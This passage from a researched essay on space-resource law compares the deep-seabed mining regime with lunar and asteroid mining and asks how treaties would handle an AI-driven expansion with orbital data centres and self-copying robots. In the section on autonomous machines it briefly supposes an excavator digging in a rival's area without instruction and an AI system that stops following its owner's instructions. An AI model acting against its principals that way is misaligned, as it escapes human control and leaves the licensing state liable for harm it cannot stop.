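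States have tried to put common heritage into practice on this scale only once, on the deep seabed. Parts of the ocean floor hold potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The 1982 convention made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its minerals, the common heritage of mankind. It also created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to "organize, regulate, and control" mining there (quoted in Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026, *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*). All parties to the convention are automatically members of the Authority.

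The Moon Agreement left its sharing rules for later, but the Law of the Sea Convention set out its own in detail. A company needed a member state to sponsor it and had to propose an area large enough for two mines, divided into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority would reserve one part for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. The company would get the other part. Since it did not know which part it would keep, it had good reason to divide the area fairly.

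Under the same rule, the Luxembourg company would have had to survey its whole deposit and split it into two parts with about 150,000 tonnes of water each. It planned to extract only 15,000 tonnes over 15 years, so giving up one part would have cost it little beyond the extra surveying. On a smaller deposit, the rule could make a mine unprofitable.

A reserved site is of little use without mining equipment, so Annex III of the convention required "every applicant, without exception" to accept rules on technology transfer. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment on the open market, a miner had to make its own technology available on fair commercial terms. The convention also required member states to help finance the Enterprise's first mine through loans and guarantees.

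Miners owed a $500,000 application fee and then an annual fee of $1 million, which they could later offset against their royalty. They could choose the royalty described above or a lower royalty plus a share of profits. The convention also capped production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

### The American refusal and the 1994 agreement

The Law of the Sea Conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. The Reagan administration objected to compulsory technology transfer, the production limits and the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the Authority's council. It also objected to a review procedure under which three-quarters of the parties could eventually change the mining rules for everyone. Ratiner had warned the Senate about most of these problems in the hearings on the Moon Agreement.

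The United States already had an alternative in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which let the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters. *Understanding Executive Order 14285* (Derrig and Hassanali, 2025) describes the act as a backstop until states agreed on a treaty. France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Japan passed similar laws, and these "reciprocating states" recognised one another's licences. Together they controlled most of the necessary technology, so a company could expect that nobody able to challenge its claim would do so.

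The Act even provided for some benefit-sharing, through a levy of 0.75 per cent of the metals' value to fund payments under a future treaty. At that rate, the lunar company would owe $3.75 million a year. The levy expired after ten years without raising anything, because nobody had started mining. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, and only two remain active, according to AMTI's *Between Rocks and a Hard Place*.

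By late 1993 the convention had enough ratifications to enter into force a year later, but nearly all of them came from developing countries. The Authority was about to open without most of the governments that could pay for it or sponsor a capable mining company. Its supporters had to choose between a strong regime without those states and a weaker one that might include them.

States chose the weaker regime in July 1994, when the UN General Assembly adopted the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). The preamble to the adopting resolution refers to "a growing reliance on market principles". The agreement overrides the convention's mining rules wherever the two conflict, and any state that has ratified the convention since then has also accepted the agreement. The International Seabed Authority's *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) combines the two in a single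 text.

| Subject | 1982 convention | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Compulsory transfer | Purchase on the open market or joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Members help finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it starts with joint ventures |
| Payments | Rates fixed in the convention | Rates comparable to those for mining on land |
| Production | Limited | No special limit |
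| Council decisions | No veto for groups of states | Major consumers or investors can block a decision as a group |
| Reserved sites | Required | Required |

The new rule on payments, reproduced in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Section 8. Financial Terms of Contracts*, is meant to give seabed miners neither an advantage nor a disadvantage compared with miners on land. This is a reasonable test for nickel, which can be mined in both places. It would not help set a royalty for lunar ice, because no company mines water on Earth to sell on the Moon.

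The concessions mostly worked. Germany, Italy, Japan, France, Britain, China and Russia had all joined the convention by 1997. The Authority now has 172 member states, as well as the European Union and a few other members, according to Tsioumanis and colleagues. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified it or the convention. Ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, and in 2012 opponents gathered the 34 senators needed to block it. In July 2026 the Authority's members elected Italy to the council on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States joined.

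In exchange for this wide membership, developing countries gave up the provisions that would have transferred the most money and equipment to them. They kept the common heritage principle, the reserved sites and a right to share in future payments. The International Seabed Authority's *Briefing Note* (2022) treated the payment system for nodules as a priority, but members were still negotiating the financial terms in 2026 and had not agreed on a rate. An older draft published by Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, would charge a royalty from the start of commercial production. By July 2026 some delegates doubted that mining would bring in enough money for a worthwhile sharing scheme, especially since the Authority might also need to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land.

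### The American order of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licences under the 1980 Act, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction. He also called for a report on a possible "international benefit-sharing mechanism". Derrig and Hassanali think this could be a first step towards reviving an old American argument that common heritage has no clear legal content. The request also suggests that the administration did not rule out sharing benefits, as long as it could do so outside the Authority.

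The main applicant is The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts from the Authority. Within days of the order, its American subsidiary applied to NOAA for two exploration licences and a permit for commercial mining in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the company's applications covered 3 million to 20 million tons of nodules a year for 20 years.

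Other companies followed, and by May 2026 eight companies were seeking American permits for national or international waters, Northey (2026) reported in *'Dot-com boom'?*. A Mongabay analysis, published in October by The Maritime Executive as *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, found that companies held or had applied for American rights to an area of the zone about half as large as the area the Authority had designated for mining there. Some of the American claims overlapped with one another, with the Authority's contracts and with its reserved sites. NOAA can settle a conflict between two of its own applicants, but no agency or court has clear power over both sides when one company has an American licence and the other has a contract from the Authority.

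NOAA has moved more slowly than the order might suggest. In July 2026 the American delegation told the Authority's council that it had not approved any of the applications. In September conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from The Metals Company without releasing the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The centre, one of the plaintiffs, called this the first such certification since Trump took office. In November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). On 4 December Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced that NOAA had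 found the company's exploration application fully compliant, which is short of a licence.

By early December 2026, the order had led to many applications, but no new licence for international waters had been announced. Nobody had started commercial seabed mining anywhere.

The United States awarded seabed leases in November, but in its own waters off American Samoa. Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026) reported that the auction went ahead although a federal judge had found that regulators broke wildlife protection law. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reported that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. Because the leases are in national waters, they do not test the common heritage principle, but they show that a government treats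 charging miners for minerals it controls as normal, so the dispute over international waters is about who may charge.

### How the Authority and other states responded

The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had warned in March 2025, when The Metals Company announced its plan, that mining outside the Authority would violate international law. The United States is not a party to the convention, so whether she is right depends partly on whether common heritage has become customary law for the seabed. Derrig and Hassanali think the American position is weak. The 1980 Act endorsed the principle, and the United States took part in the Authority's work as an observer until 2024 without persistently objecting to the principle. By signing the 1994 agreement, the United States also arguably accepted a duty not to defeat the agreement's purpose. But no court is likely to rule on the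 question, because the United States does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and would probably refuse arbitration.

In July 2026 the Authority's members unanimously supported its exclusive mandate. China, Russia and the African Group were among those worried that applications made outside the convention overlapped with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved sites, roughly the size of Austria. But members could not reach consensus on asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the convention's court for mining disputes, for an advisory opinion.

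The Authority has more power over its own contractors but has struggled to use it. In January 2026 Carvalho asked 21 contractors to report anything that might put them in breach of their obligations, including their duty to respect the Authority's control of mining. All replied that they had nothing to report. The Metals Company's two subsidiaries then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber over the inquiry. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the case as the chamber's first contentious proceedings. On 18 July the chamber told the Authority to clarify its procedure and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute.

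Days later, the council extended the exploration contract of the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary. Several governments stressed that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace objected that data collected under that contract had informed the application to the United States. If so, the company used exclusive rights from the Authority to prepare a mine that the Authority would not regulate.

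The Authority also has no finished mining code to offer as an alternative. In 2021 Nauru triggered a clause that gave the council until summer 2023 to complete the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2024). The council missed the deadline, and in July 2026 it was working on the third version of a consolidated text. Its next session is in March 2027. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause, up from 37 a year earlier, mainly because scientists know so little about the animals that live on the deep seabed.

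Many contractors have spent much less on exploration than planned, and they blame the missing rules. This gives some support to Ratiner's argument that an unfinished regime deters investors. But the missing rules have deterred them only partly, since companies and governments have paid for exploration under the Authority's contracts for 25 years.

The reciprocating states have since joined the convention, so other countries no longer promise to recognise American seabed mining licences. Derrig and Hassanali expect that a company relying on one could have trouble selling its metals or raising money. Clifford Chance's *The race to mine the seabed* (2026) warns investors that the competing frameworks create uncertainty.

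### What the seabed can teach about space

Near-universal membership matters mainly because of this commercial pressure. A seabed miner has to refine its nodules and sell the metal, often to customers or through banks in countries that belong to the Authority. A company could mine lunar ice under an American licence and sell it to an American base a few kilometres away, without the ice passing through a port where another government could refuse it. Platinum brought back from an asteroid would be more like nodules, because it would have to be sold on the ordinary metals market.

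More states would also side with the United States on space resources than on the seabed. Its seabed policy is an exception among industrial states, whereas four other countries have space mining laws and many more have signed the Artemis Accords. This group resembles the network of reciprocating states in the 1980s, which included two of the four, Italy and Japan. Most members gave up that network once they could get acceptable terms in a wider regime. Supporters of national licensing might do the same if a common framework gave their companies secure sites at a modest cost. The United States is the least certain to do so, since it stayed out of the seabed regime even after other states had met most of its demands.

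The legal argument against unilateral mining is also weaker in space. The parties to the 1982 convention agreed that only the Authority may authorise seabed mining. The Outer Space Treaty has no such rule, and only the Moon Agreement's few parties have accepted the common heritage principle for the Moon. The United States has also openly objected to the Moon Agreement since 2020, whereas its own seabed law endorses the principle for minerals on the ocean floor.

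A standing institution is useful even when it cannot stop a determined outsider. Because the Authority had a map of its reserved sites, it could work out how far the new applications overlapped with them. It could also investigate its contractors, and they could challenge it in court. COPUOS has no contracts, no map of mining sites and no court. But an institution can still be slow to make rules. The Authority has worked for more than three decades without finishing its mining code. A space regime might avoid one cause of that delay, because the Moon has no known ecosystems for mining to destroy.

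The 1994 terms are a more realistic starting point for space than the 1982 terms. Compulsory technology transfer lost the support of the states that had the technology, and it would be harder to get states to accept it for rockets. States are more likely to accept a low royalty, though the royalty from a single mine would be too small to matter to most countries.

Reserved sites may be the most promising part of the seabed regime to copy. They survived the 1994 revision, a miner with a large deposit would lose little to them, and they would leave latecomers some ice to mine once they could reach it. Reserving sites would require a body to keep the register and a rule to stop an operator from surveying a site under one regime and then mining it under another. Every major licensing state would also have to respect the reserved sites, which the United States has not yet promised to do on the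 seabed.

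## Which resources and actors of an AI-driven expansion the rules would reach

The texts on space resources suit mines like the one in the example, where a few excavators supply water to a few bases. Some researchers expect advanced AI to produce a much larger and faster industry that builds most of its own machines and goes into space for energy as well as materials. The existing texts and drafts would cover the mines in such an expansion fairly well, but would cover its power supply and the machines built by other machines much less well.

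### The scenario and its weak points

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the number of AI systems that could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because each system needs about a tenth as much computing power as the year before and the supply of hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If AI systems did as much research as humans in one year, and these trends continued, they would do at least 25 times as much the next. The paper concludes that this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and that a very rapid industrial expansion would likely follow. It lists "races to grab offworld resources" among the problems to prepare for.

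Industry could grow this fast only if machines also supplied the labour. At present, a country that wants twice as many factories needs more people to build and run them. If robots could do that work, factories could make robots that built more factories, and the size of the workforce would no longer limit growth.

Growth of this kind would eventually exceed the energy available on Earth. People use roughly 20 terawatts of power, and Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use would match that supply after about thirteen doublings. This would take around 450 years at 2 per cent growth a year, but only thirteen years for an industry that doubled every year. The Sun's total output is about two billion times what Earth receives, so an industry that needed more energy would have a strong reason to leave the planet.

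Parts of this are open to doubt. The 25-fold figure assumes that recent trends last until AI matches human research effort, and the paper forecasts that the largest training runs will reach power and other limits after growing roughly another 10,000-fold. It also forecasts slower progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Lunar mining is surely one of these, since engineers have to land an excavator to learn how well it works in the dust.

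The step from research to industry is even less certain. A factory needs thousands of different parts, and a lunar factory would have to import any it could not make, probably including computer chips for a long time. Annual doubling is therefore better used to test the rules than to forecast growth.

### Orbital data centres and the definition of a resource

Companies have already asked to put computing in orbit on a large scale. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres, at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. About 15,000 working satellites were in orbit at the time. Blue Origin applied in March for up to 51,600. Operators often launch far fewer satellites than they apply for.

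The main attraction of computing in orbit is sunlight, because a satellite in the right orbit almost never enters Earth's shadow. SpaceX said in February, when it took over the AI company xAI, that launching a million tonnes of computing satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of capacity annually. That is about a fifth of average US electricity consumption.

A data centre in orbit uses sunlight, a place in orbit and some radio spectrum. The three main texts treat these as follows.

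| Subject | Moon Agreement | Building blocks (2019) | UN draft (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources covered | "Natural resources", undefined | Recoverable non-living resources | "Include" recoverable non-living resources |
| Sunlight | Not mentioned | Excluded, except at scarce sites | Excluded, in brackets |
| Orbits | Covers orbits around the Moon but not Earth orbits | Excluded | Excluded, in brackets |
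| Radio spectrum | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded, in brackets |
| Outer limit | Solar system | Solar system | None |

The Moon Agreement would not apply to the SpaceX satellites, because COPUOS recorded in 1979 that the agreement's references to orbits do not cover objects that stay in orbit around Earth. It might apply to collectors orbiting the Sun, but only if the Sun counts as a "celestial body", which the agreement does not settle.

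The UN draft would not cover the satellites if its bracketed words are kept. In the July 2025 text by Freeland and Ahmed, these words exclude orbits, spectrum, solar energy and "other resources not of a physical nature". The scope has been an open question from the start of the talks. When UNOOSA asked governments for their views in 2022, the first item on its list was which types of space resources the working group should cover. In *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025) compare governments' positions on key issues, including the definition, and conclude that the draft does not remove the fundamental disagreements. Members can still revise the consolidated draft of September 2026, as Ünüvar notes, so the exclusion is not final.

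There is a good case for the exclusion. Without it, a government could argue that sunlight is a natural, non-living resource that solar panels recover. Operating any weather satellite would then be a "space resource activity", with duties to report the results and restore the area afterwards. The International Telecommunication Union also has its own rules for spectrum and orbits. Its constitution calls them "limited natural resources" to which countries should have equitable access, although under the exclusion they would not count as space resources.

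But the ITU's rules would cover only part of what these satellites do. SpaceX plans to send most of their data by laser, which the ITU does not regulate. In low orbits the ITU coordinates radio signals but does not allocate physical room, so no international body decides how many satellites can safely share a band of altitudes. The Outer Space Treaty still requires due regard for others, and it makes the United States responsible for what SpaceX does. The draft principles would not support a country's claim to a share of the gains from this use of space.

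The Hague building blocks treat sunlight more precisely than the UN wording does. The Hague Space Resources Governance Working Group's 2017 draft excluded all energy from the Sun, but the final text, as submitted by Luxembourg and the Netherlands, excludes it "except when collected from unique and scarce locations". That exception fits the ridges near the lunar poles, where a company's solar towers could occupy the best ground and shade anything built behind them. Under the building blocks, the company could seek a priority right there and would be subject to the benefit-sharing provisions. The UN wording has no such exception, so the principles would cover a mine on a crater floor but might not cover a solar power station on the rim.

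The Hague exception for "unique and scarce locations" probably does not extend to orbits, because the same footnote excludes satellite orbits without any exception. Orbits that follow the line between day and night could otherwise qualify, since satellites in them get almost constant sunlight and room there is limited.

### Machines built in space

SpaceX's February announcement also proposed factories on the Moon that would make satellites from lunar materials. An electromagnetic launcher would then fire the satellites into deep space. At that stage the company would be mining, so the rules on space resources would start to apply.

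The rules might not apply for long. The building blocks exclude "secondary utilization", meaning the use of raw materials after extraction, so they cover digging up and refining aluminium but not turning it into satellites. The UN draft applies to activities whose "primary" purpose is finding, extracting or using resources, though "primary" is still in brackets. If it stays, a company that mined only to supply its own factory could claim that its primary purpose was computing. A proposal from an unnamed member, the one that calls the principles "enabling", also covers the use of products derived from space resources.

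Older treaties on registration and liability have a different problem, because they depend on an object having been launched. The 1975 Registration Convention requires a state to register an object that is "launched into earth orbit or beyond". Under the Liability Convention, victims claim against a "launching State", meaning a state that launches the object, has it launched, or provides the territory or facility for the launch.

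Suppose an American company lands a robot on the Moon. The robot builds a second one from lunar metal and imported chips, and the second builds a third entirely from local materials. The conventions clearly cover the first robot. They arguably cover the second, because its chips came from Earth and the conventions treat component parts as space objects. But nobody launched the third, so if it cut a rival's power cable, the rival's government would struggle to bring a claim under the Liability Convention. A satellite fired from the Moon is an easier case, since firing it looks like a launch and neither convention requires a launch to start on Earth.

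The Hague group left this gap open. Its 2017 draft defined a space object as one launched from Earth, but added a note that this included objects made from space resources. The 2019 text keeps the definition but drops the note. Instead, block 6 gives states jurisdiction over space-made products only if they are used in mining, which would cover an excavator made on the Moon but not a data centre made there. States would have to report any space-made products left at a site when work ended, but would not have to register them.

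The UN draft lists the registration of objects "constructed in outer space using space resources" and liability for damage only as subjects for possible later work. The Moon Agreement goes further, giving states jurisdiction under Article 12 over "their" vehicles, equipment and installations on the Moon, whether or not anyone launched them. Article 14 recognises that more extensive activity may require detailed new arrangements on liability, though the parties have never negotiated any.

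Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty narrows the gap, because it makes states responsible for activities regardless of where a machine was built. The rival's government could still complain that the United States had breached its duty of due regard. But it couldn't use the special claims procedure, and it might not know which state to approach. If each robot built one copy of itself a year, the first would become about a thousand after ten years, and the public register might list only one of them.

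### Dismantling asteroids and moons

A fast-growing industry could consume whole celestial bodies. An asteroid one kilometre across, with a density of 2 tonnes per cubic metre, has a mass of about a billion tonnes. At a steady million tonnes a year, it would last a thousand years. If production started at that level and doubled annually, the asteroid would be gone in just over ten years. Total production would exceed the mass of Phobos, the larger moon of Mars, in the twenty-fourth year. (This assumes that all the material is usable, which it would not be.)

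The UN draft's proposed duty to avoid destroying a celestial body is in Part 2, so delegations had no common understanding on it in July 2025. The clauses in Part 1 on restoration and free access do not fit well when a company turns a whole asteroid into satellites. Nobody can restore the asteroid, and the company could argue that it never blocked anyone's access, though critics could reply that using up the asteroid permanently excluded everyone.

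Article 7 of the Moon Agreement sets a stricter rule for its parties, protecting the "existing balance" of a body's environment. COPUOS's understanding of that article would allow an ordinary mine, but it is hard to see how it could allow the removal of an entire moon.

A complete ban on destroying celestial bodies would be difficult to defend, because the main asteroid belt contains more than a million bodies at least a kilometre across, and losing one would leave plenty for science and for latecomers. Phobos, however, is one of only two Martian moons and could not be replaced. The UN draft lists separate rules for different types of celestial bodies as a subject for later work. Such rules could let states permit the use of small asteroids while protecting moons. They would also need to limit total consumption, because permission to consume any small asteroid could eventually lead to the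 loss of most of them.

Large structures in space could also affect Earth. Under Principle 5 of the UN draft, states are to avoid adverse changes in Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter "or otherwise". The phrase "or otherwise" could cover a swarm of collectors that blocked some of the sunlight reaching Earth. But Principle 5 applies to space resource activities, so if solar energy is not a space resource, the principle might govern mining material for the collectors but not operating them.

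### Beyond the solar system

The Moon Agreement and the building blocks apply only within the solar system. The UN draft and the Outer Space Treaty have no such limit, so the non-appropriation rule would apply to a planet around another star. A state that sent machines there could not lawfully claim the planet, but it would have no obligations under the Moon Agreement's common heritage principle, even if it were a party to the agreement.

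This gap has no practical importance today. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, would need more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, which is far beyond present technology, would take a little over forty years. Its government would then wait eight and a half years for the answer to any question. The treaty's requirement of "continuing supervision" would have little effect at that distance, so the government would have to set most of its conditions before departure.

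### Responsibility for autonomous machines and powerful companies

Autonomy alone does not remove a machine from the treaty's scope. Suppose that, without human instruction, the Luxembourg company's excavator starts digging in the Emirati company's strip because the ice is better there. Luxembourg is responsible under Article VI, whether a person or the machine made the decision, because the excavator is the company's equipment and the digging is part of an activity that Luxembourg licensed.

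Getting compensation would be harder. For damage in space, the Liability Convention requires fault by a state or by "persons", and an excavator is neither. The UAE would have to show that someone had designed, tested or supervised the machine badly. If the company had followed good practice and the machine had still behaved unexpectedly, the claim might fail. The claim would be stronger if the machine caused damage on the Earth's surface, where the convention does not require fault.

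The UN draft has a similar weakness. Under Principle 8, states are to refrain from "intentional actions" that may cause harmful interference, but nobody intended the excavator to cross the boundary. Deleting "intentional" would solve this, though cautious governments might not accept responsibility for every accident.

Continuing supervision would also have to change. One government employee could not follow the decisions of ten thousand robots, but a government could require the company to keep records, set limits that the robots cannot change, and maintain a way to stop them. The government could also use AI systems to monitor the robots. The additional principle headed "Control", one of the proposals from unnamed members in the July text, would have mining carried out "under the control of States". This sounds stricter than supervision and might require a government to be able to intervene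 directly.

The rules are harder to apply if the company goes bankrupt and its robots keep working and building copies of themselves. Luxembourg would probably remain responsible for the activity it authorised, at least for failing to arrange a shutdown. It would keep jurisdiction over the original robots if it had registered them. The copies might not be registered anywhere, and an ownerless fleet would not be an operator under the building blocks, which define an operator as a governmental, international or non-governmental "entity". States could reduce this uncertainty by making each licence cover every machine that the licensed machines build.

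The same reasoning applies if an AI system stops following its owner's instructions. The treaty gives such a system no legal standing and has no separate rule for it. Other governments would hold the state that licensed the operation responsible, even if that state could no longer stop the system.

A company could also obey its owners and still be too powerful for its government to control. Article VI has no exception for weak states. If a country with a public budget of $5 billion licensed a company that earned $500 billion a year in space, the country would be responsible for all the company's activities there. It could withdraw the licence, but it would still be responsible for harm done while it was the appropriate state, and it might be unable to pay for serious damage.

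States other than the licensing state may share liability for machines launched from Earth. Under the Liability Convention, all the launching states are jointly liable, so a victim could claim the full amount from a richer country whose territory was used for the launch. If a company builds a robot entirely on the Moon, there may be no launching state, and the victim would have to rely on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty to claim from the licensing state alone.

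The company could also move its headquarters to a country with looser rules, much as shipowners register vessels under foreign flags. It would be unclear whether the old state, the new one or both counted as "appropriate". The UN draft uses the same undefined term. It would require the appropriate state to review and authorise an operation before it starts, but has no procedure for transferring an operation already under way.

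## Whether the rules would hold if expansion were fast

States could extend the rules to orbiting data centres and robots built on the Moon, but a government or company far ahead of its rivals might still disregard them. This risk is hard to judge, partly because people mean several things when they say a rule "binds".

### What it means for a rule to bind

A rule binds in law if a state that breaks it has a duty to stop and, usually, to repair the harm. It binds through self-interest if the state would lose something it values by breaking it, such as money, partners or a market. It binds over time if a state that accepted it as one of several equals still complies after pulling far ahead of the others.

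A rule can do one of these without the others. A speed limit is a legal duty even if nobody penalizes drivers for breaking it. A member who ignores a club's dress code may lose their membership, even though no court would uphold the code.

| Text | Legal duty | Cost of a breach | Would it survive a shift in power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Agreement | Yes, for 17 states | Low | Untested, since no major space power has joined |
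| Artemis Accords | None of their own | Real for NASA's partners, low for the United States | Unlikely |
| Building blocks | None | None until states create the register | Unlikely, though registered rights might last |
| UN draft | None of its own | Low, mainly to reputation | Unlikely, though wide support would help |

The Moon Agreement is the only one of the four that creates legal duties, but its main duty on resources is to negotiate a regime later. A breach would lead to consultations and perhaps to the Secretary-General helping to settle the dispute. A party could also leave on one year's notice, as Saudi Arabia did.

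Under the Accords, the consequences of a breach depend on who commits it. If Italy ignored an American safety zone, NASA could leave Italian astronauts and equipment off its missions. Italy has nothing comparable to withhold from the United States. The text NASA published also has no withdrawal clause, so a signatory could drop the commitment immediately.

Operators that broke the building blocks' rules would face a penalty only if states set up the register and refused to recognise those operators' priority rights. The blocks do not spell out that penalty. The UN principles would add no duties, but several repeat the Outer Space Treaty. A party to the treaty that annexed a crater would breach it as well as ignore the principles.

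Experts disagree about how well the treaty is holding. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, considers the space treaties the only rules that spacefaring nations "universally and consistently observe". The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us*, argue that the institutions built around them in the Cold War no longer work as intended. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review also describes the treaty's norms as eroding, citing Russia's 2024 veto of a UN resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The veto did not breach the treaty, however, and no state has claimed any part of the Moon or another celestial body as its territory, though none has yet had much to gain from doing so.

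### How long agreement takes

The UN General Assembly asked for a Moon treaty in November 1971 and adopted one eight years later. The agreement entered into force nearly thirteen years after the request. Space resources have been on the Legal Subcommittee's agenda since 2017, so if the working group finishes on time, states will have taken ten years to reach non-binding principles.

The table compares these periods with two imagined rates of change, which are illustrations, not forecasts. In one, each year brings as much technological progress as ten ordinary years. In the other, space industry doubles in size every year.

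| Procedure | Time taken | Ordinary progress in that time, at ten times the pace | Growth of an industry that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, from first drafts to the Assembly's approval | 6 months | 5 years | 1.4-fold |
| Notice to leave the treaty | 1 year | 10 years | 2-fold |
| Moon Agreement, from request to adoption | 8 years | 80 years | 256-fold |
| UN talks on space resources | 10 years | 100 years | 1,024-fold |
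| Moon Agreement, from request to entry into force | 13 years | 130 years | 8,192-fold |

The Legal Subcommittee meets once a year, so if progress were ten times faster, a decade of ordinary progress would happen between sessions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to a world in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI could speed up drafting and translation, but it could do less to shorten the time ministers need to decide or parliaments need to ratify.

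The first row shows that diplomacy can be quick. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts of the Outer Space Treaty in June 1966, and the General Assembly approved the text that December. They could build on the declaration of 1963, and both wanted a treaty. Today's principles, even if not binding, might give a similar head start if the leading powers later want an agreement as much as those two did.

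Nobody knows how soon AI might speed things up this much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls it fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers within a decade or two. It also says that the growth in computing power behind recent progress could end and algorithms could improve more slowly, in which case AI might matter only about as much as personal computers or the internet did.

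If the acceleration began in 2030, the 2027 principles might be the only new global text in place. If it began in 2040, states would have had thirteen years after the principles, as long as the Moon Agreement took. They might have a little longer in either case, because industry in space would probably accelerate some time after the AI that designed it.

### The argument for agreeing early

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons to negotiate before the acceleration starts. Rules can last a long time once states adopt them, as with the Outer Space Treaty, which has gone almost sixty years without amendment. Institutions take years to build. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

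The paper argues that when two rivals each think they might win everything, a state should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, because the first resources it gains matter more than the last. For example, if a state values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good, a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth about 4.5 units and a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth 2.

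A clear favourite would also have reason to settle. If one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the gamble is worth 8 units to it, the same as a guaranteed 64 per cent share. Its rival's 20 per cent chance is worth no more than a guaranteed 4 per cent share. Both would therefore do well to accept any split that gives the favourite between 64 and 96 per cent. Once the favourite has won everything, it no longer has a reason to accept a split.

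This argument depends on states caring about how much they have. A government that cares mainly about having more than its rival might still prefer the gamble, because even a large share would leave the rival able to compete.

The argument also does not explain why the leading powers would share with the hundred or so other countries. The United States and China may each be unsure which of them will lead, and that uncertainty can explain why they would make a deal with each other. But a country like Bolivia knows that it will not lead, so uncertainty gives neither power a reason to share with it.

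Some smaller countries do have something to bargain with. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control parts of the advanced chip supply chain that are essential and slow to replicate. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, is also a party to the Moon Agreement and a sponsor of the building blocks.

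States may hesitate to fix rules for an industry they do not understand. One answer is to make the first rules temporary. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the State Department's legal adviser once offered as a model for the Moon. Its founders started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The interim agreements helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the organisation.

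Another answer is a rule that takes effect only when a measurable threshold is reached. Forethought suggests restrictions that would start once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. This threshold is much more precise than the Moon Agreement's "about to become feasible", but it might give little warning. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at about $70 billion. Together they come to around 0.3 per cent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. If the combined space figure doubled every year, it would pass 1 per cent of today's world economy in less than two years.

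Most of that money also comes from satellite services rather than mining, so cheap broadband could trigger the rule. A threshold in tonnes extracted would fit better. Basing reviews on the industry's size would also help them keep pace with its growth. If reviews came every five years, an industry that doubled yearly would grow 32-fold between them.

### Why a leader might ignore the rules or leave

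The opposing argument is that promises made between equals lose their force when one of them no longer needs the others. A lead in AI could become a lead in robots, then in launches, then in energy and materials from space. Each step would make the leader less dependent on foreign partners and markets, so it would lose less by breaking its promises.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* favours early agreement, but describes how a country or company could put huge solar farms in space while the law was still unclear. Their physical presence would then be hard to challenge. The paper compares this with Russia, which had better weapons than many of its neighbours and expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. In space, though, the leader could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone.

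The treaties are easy to leave. A state can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice, because it wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited. Withdrawing from the Outer Space Treaty might not end the duty of non-appropriation if that duty is also customary law, but a state willing to abandon a treaty may give little weight to customary law.

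A leading state would probably not need to leave the treaty. It could call its safety zones reasonable and its mines consistent with Article II, and let others try to prove otherwise. Vaguer rules would make this easier. Staying would have fewer drawbacks than withdrawing, and the treaty would still protect the state's equipment.

80,000 Hours raises a more general doubt that later decisions may erase the effects of early work on space governance. It considers this especially likely if transformative AI arrives first and changes the political order. The guide adds that early rules might be worse than rules that states could write later, with more knowledge.

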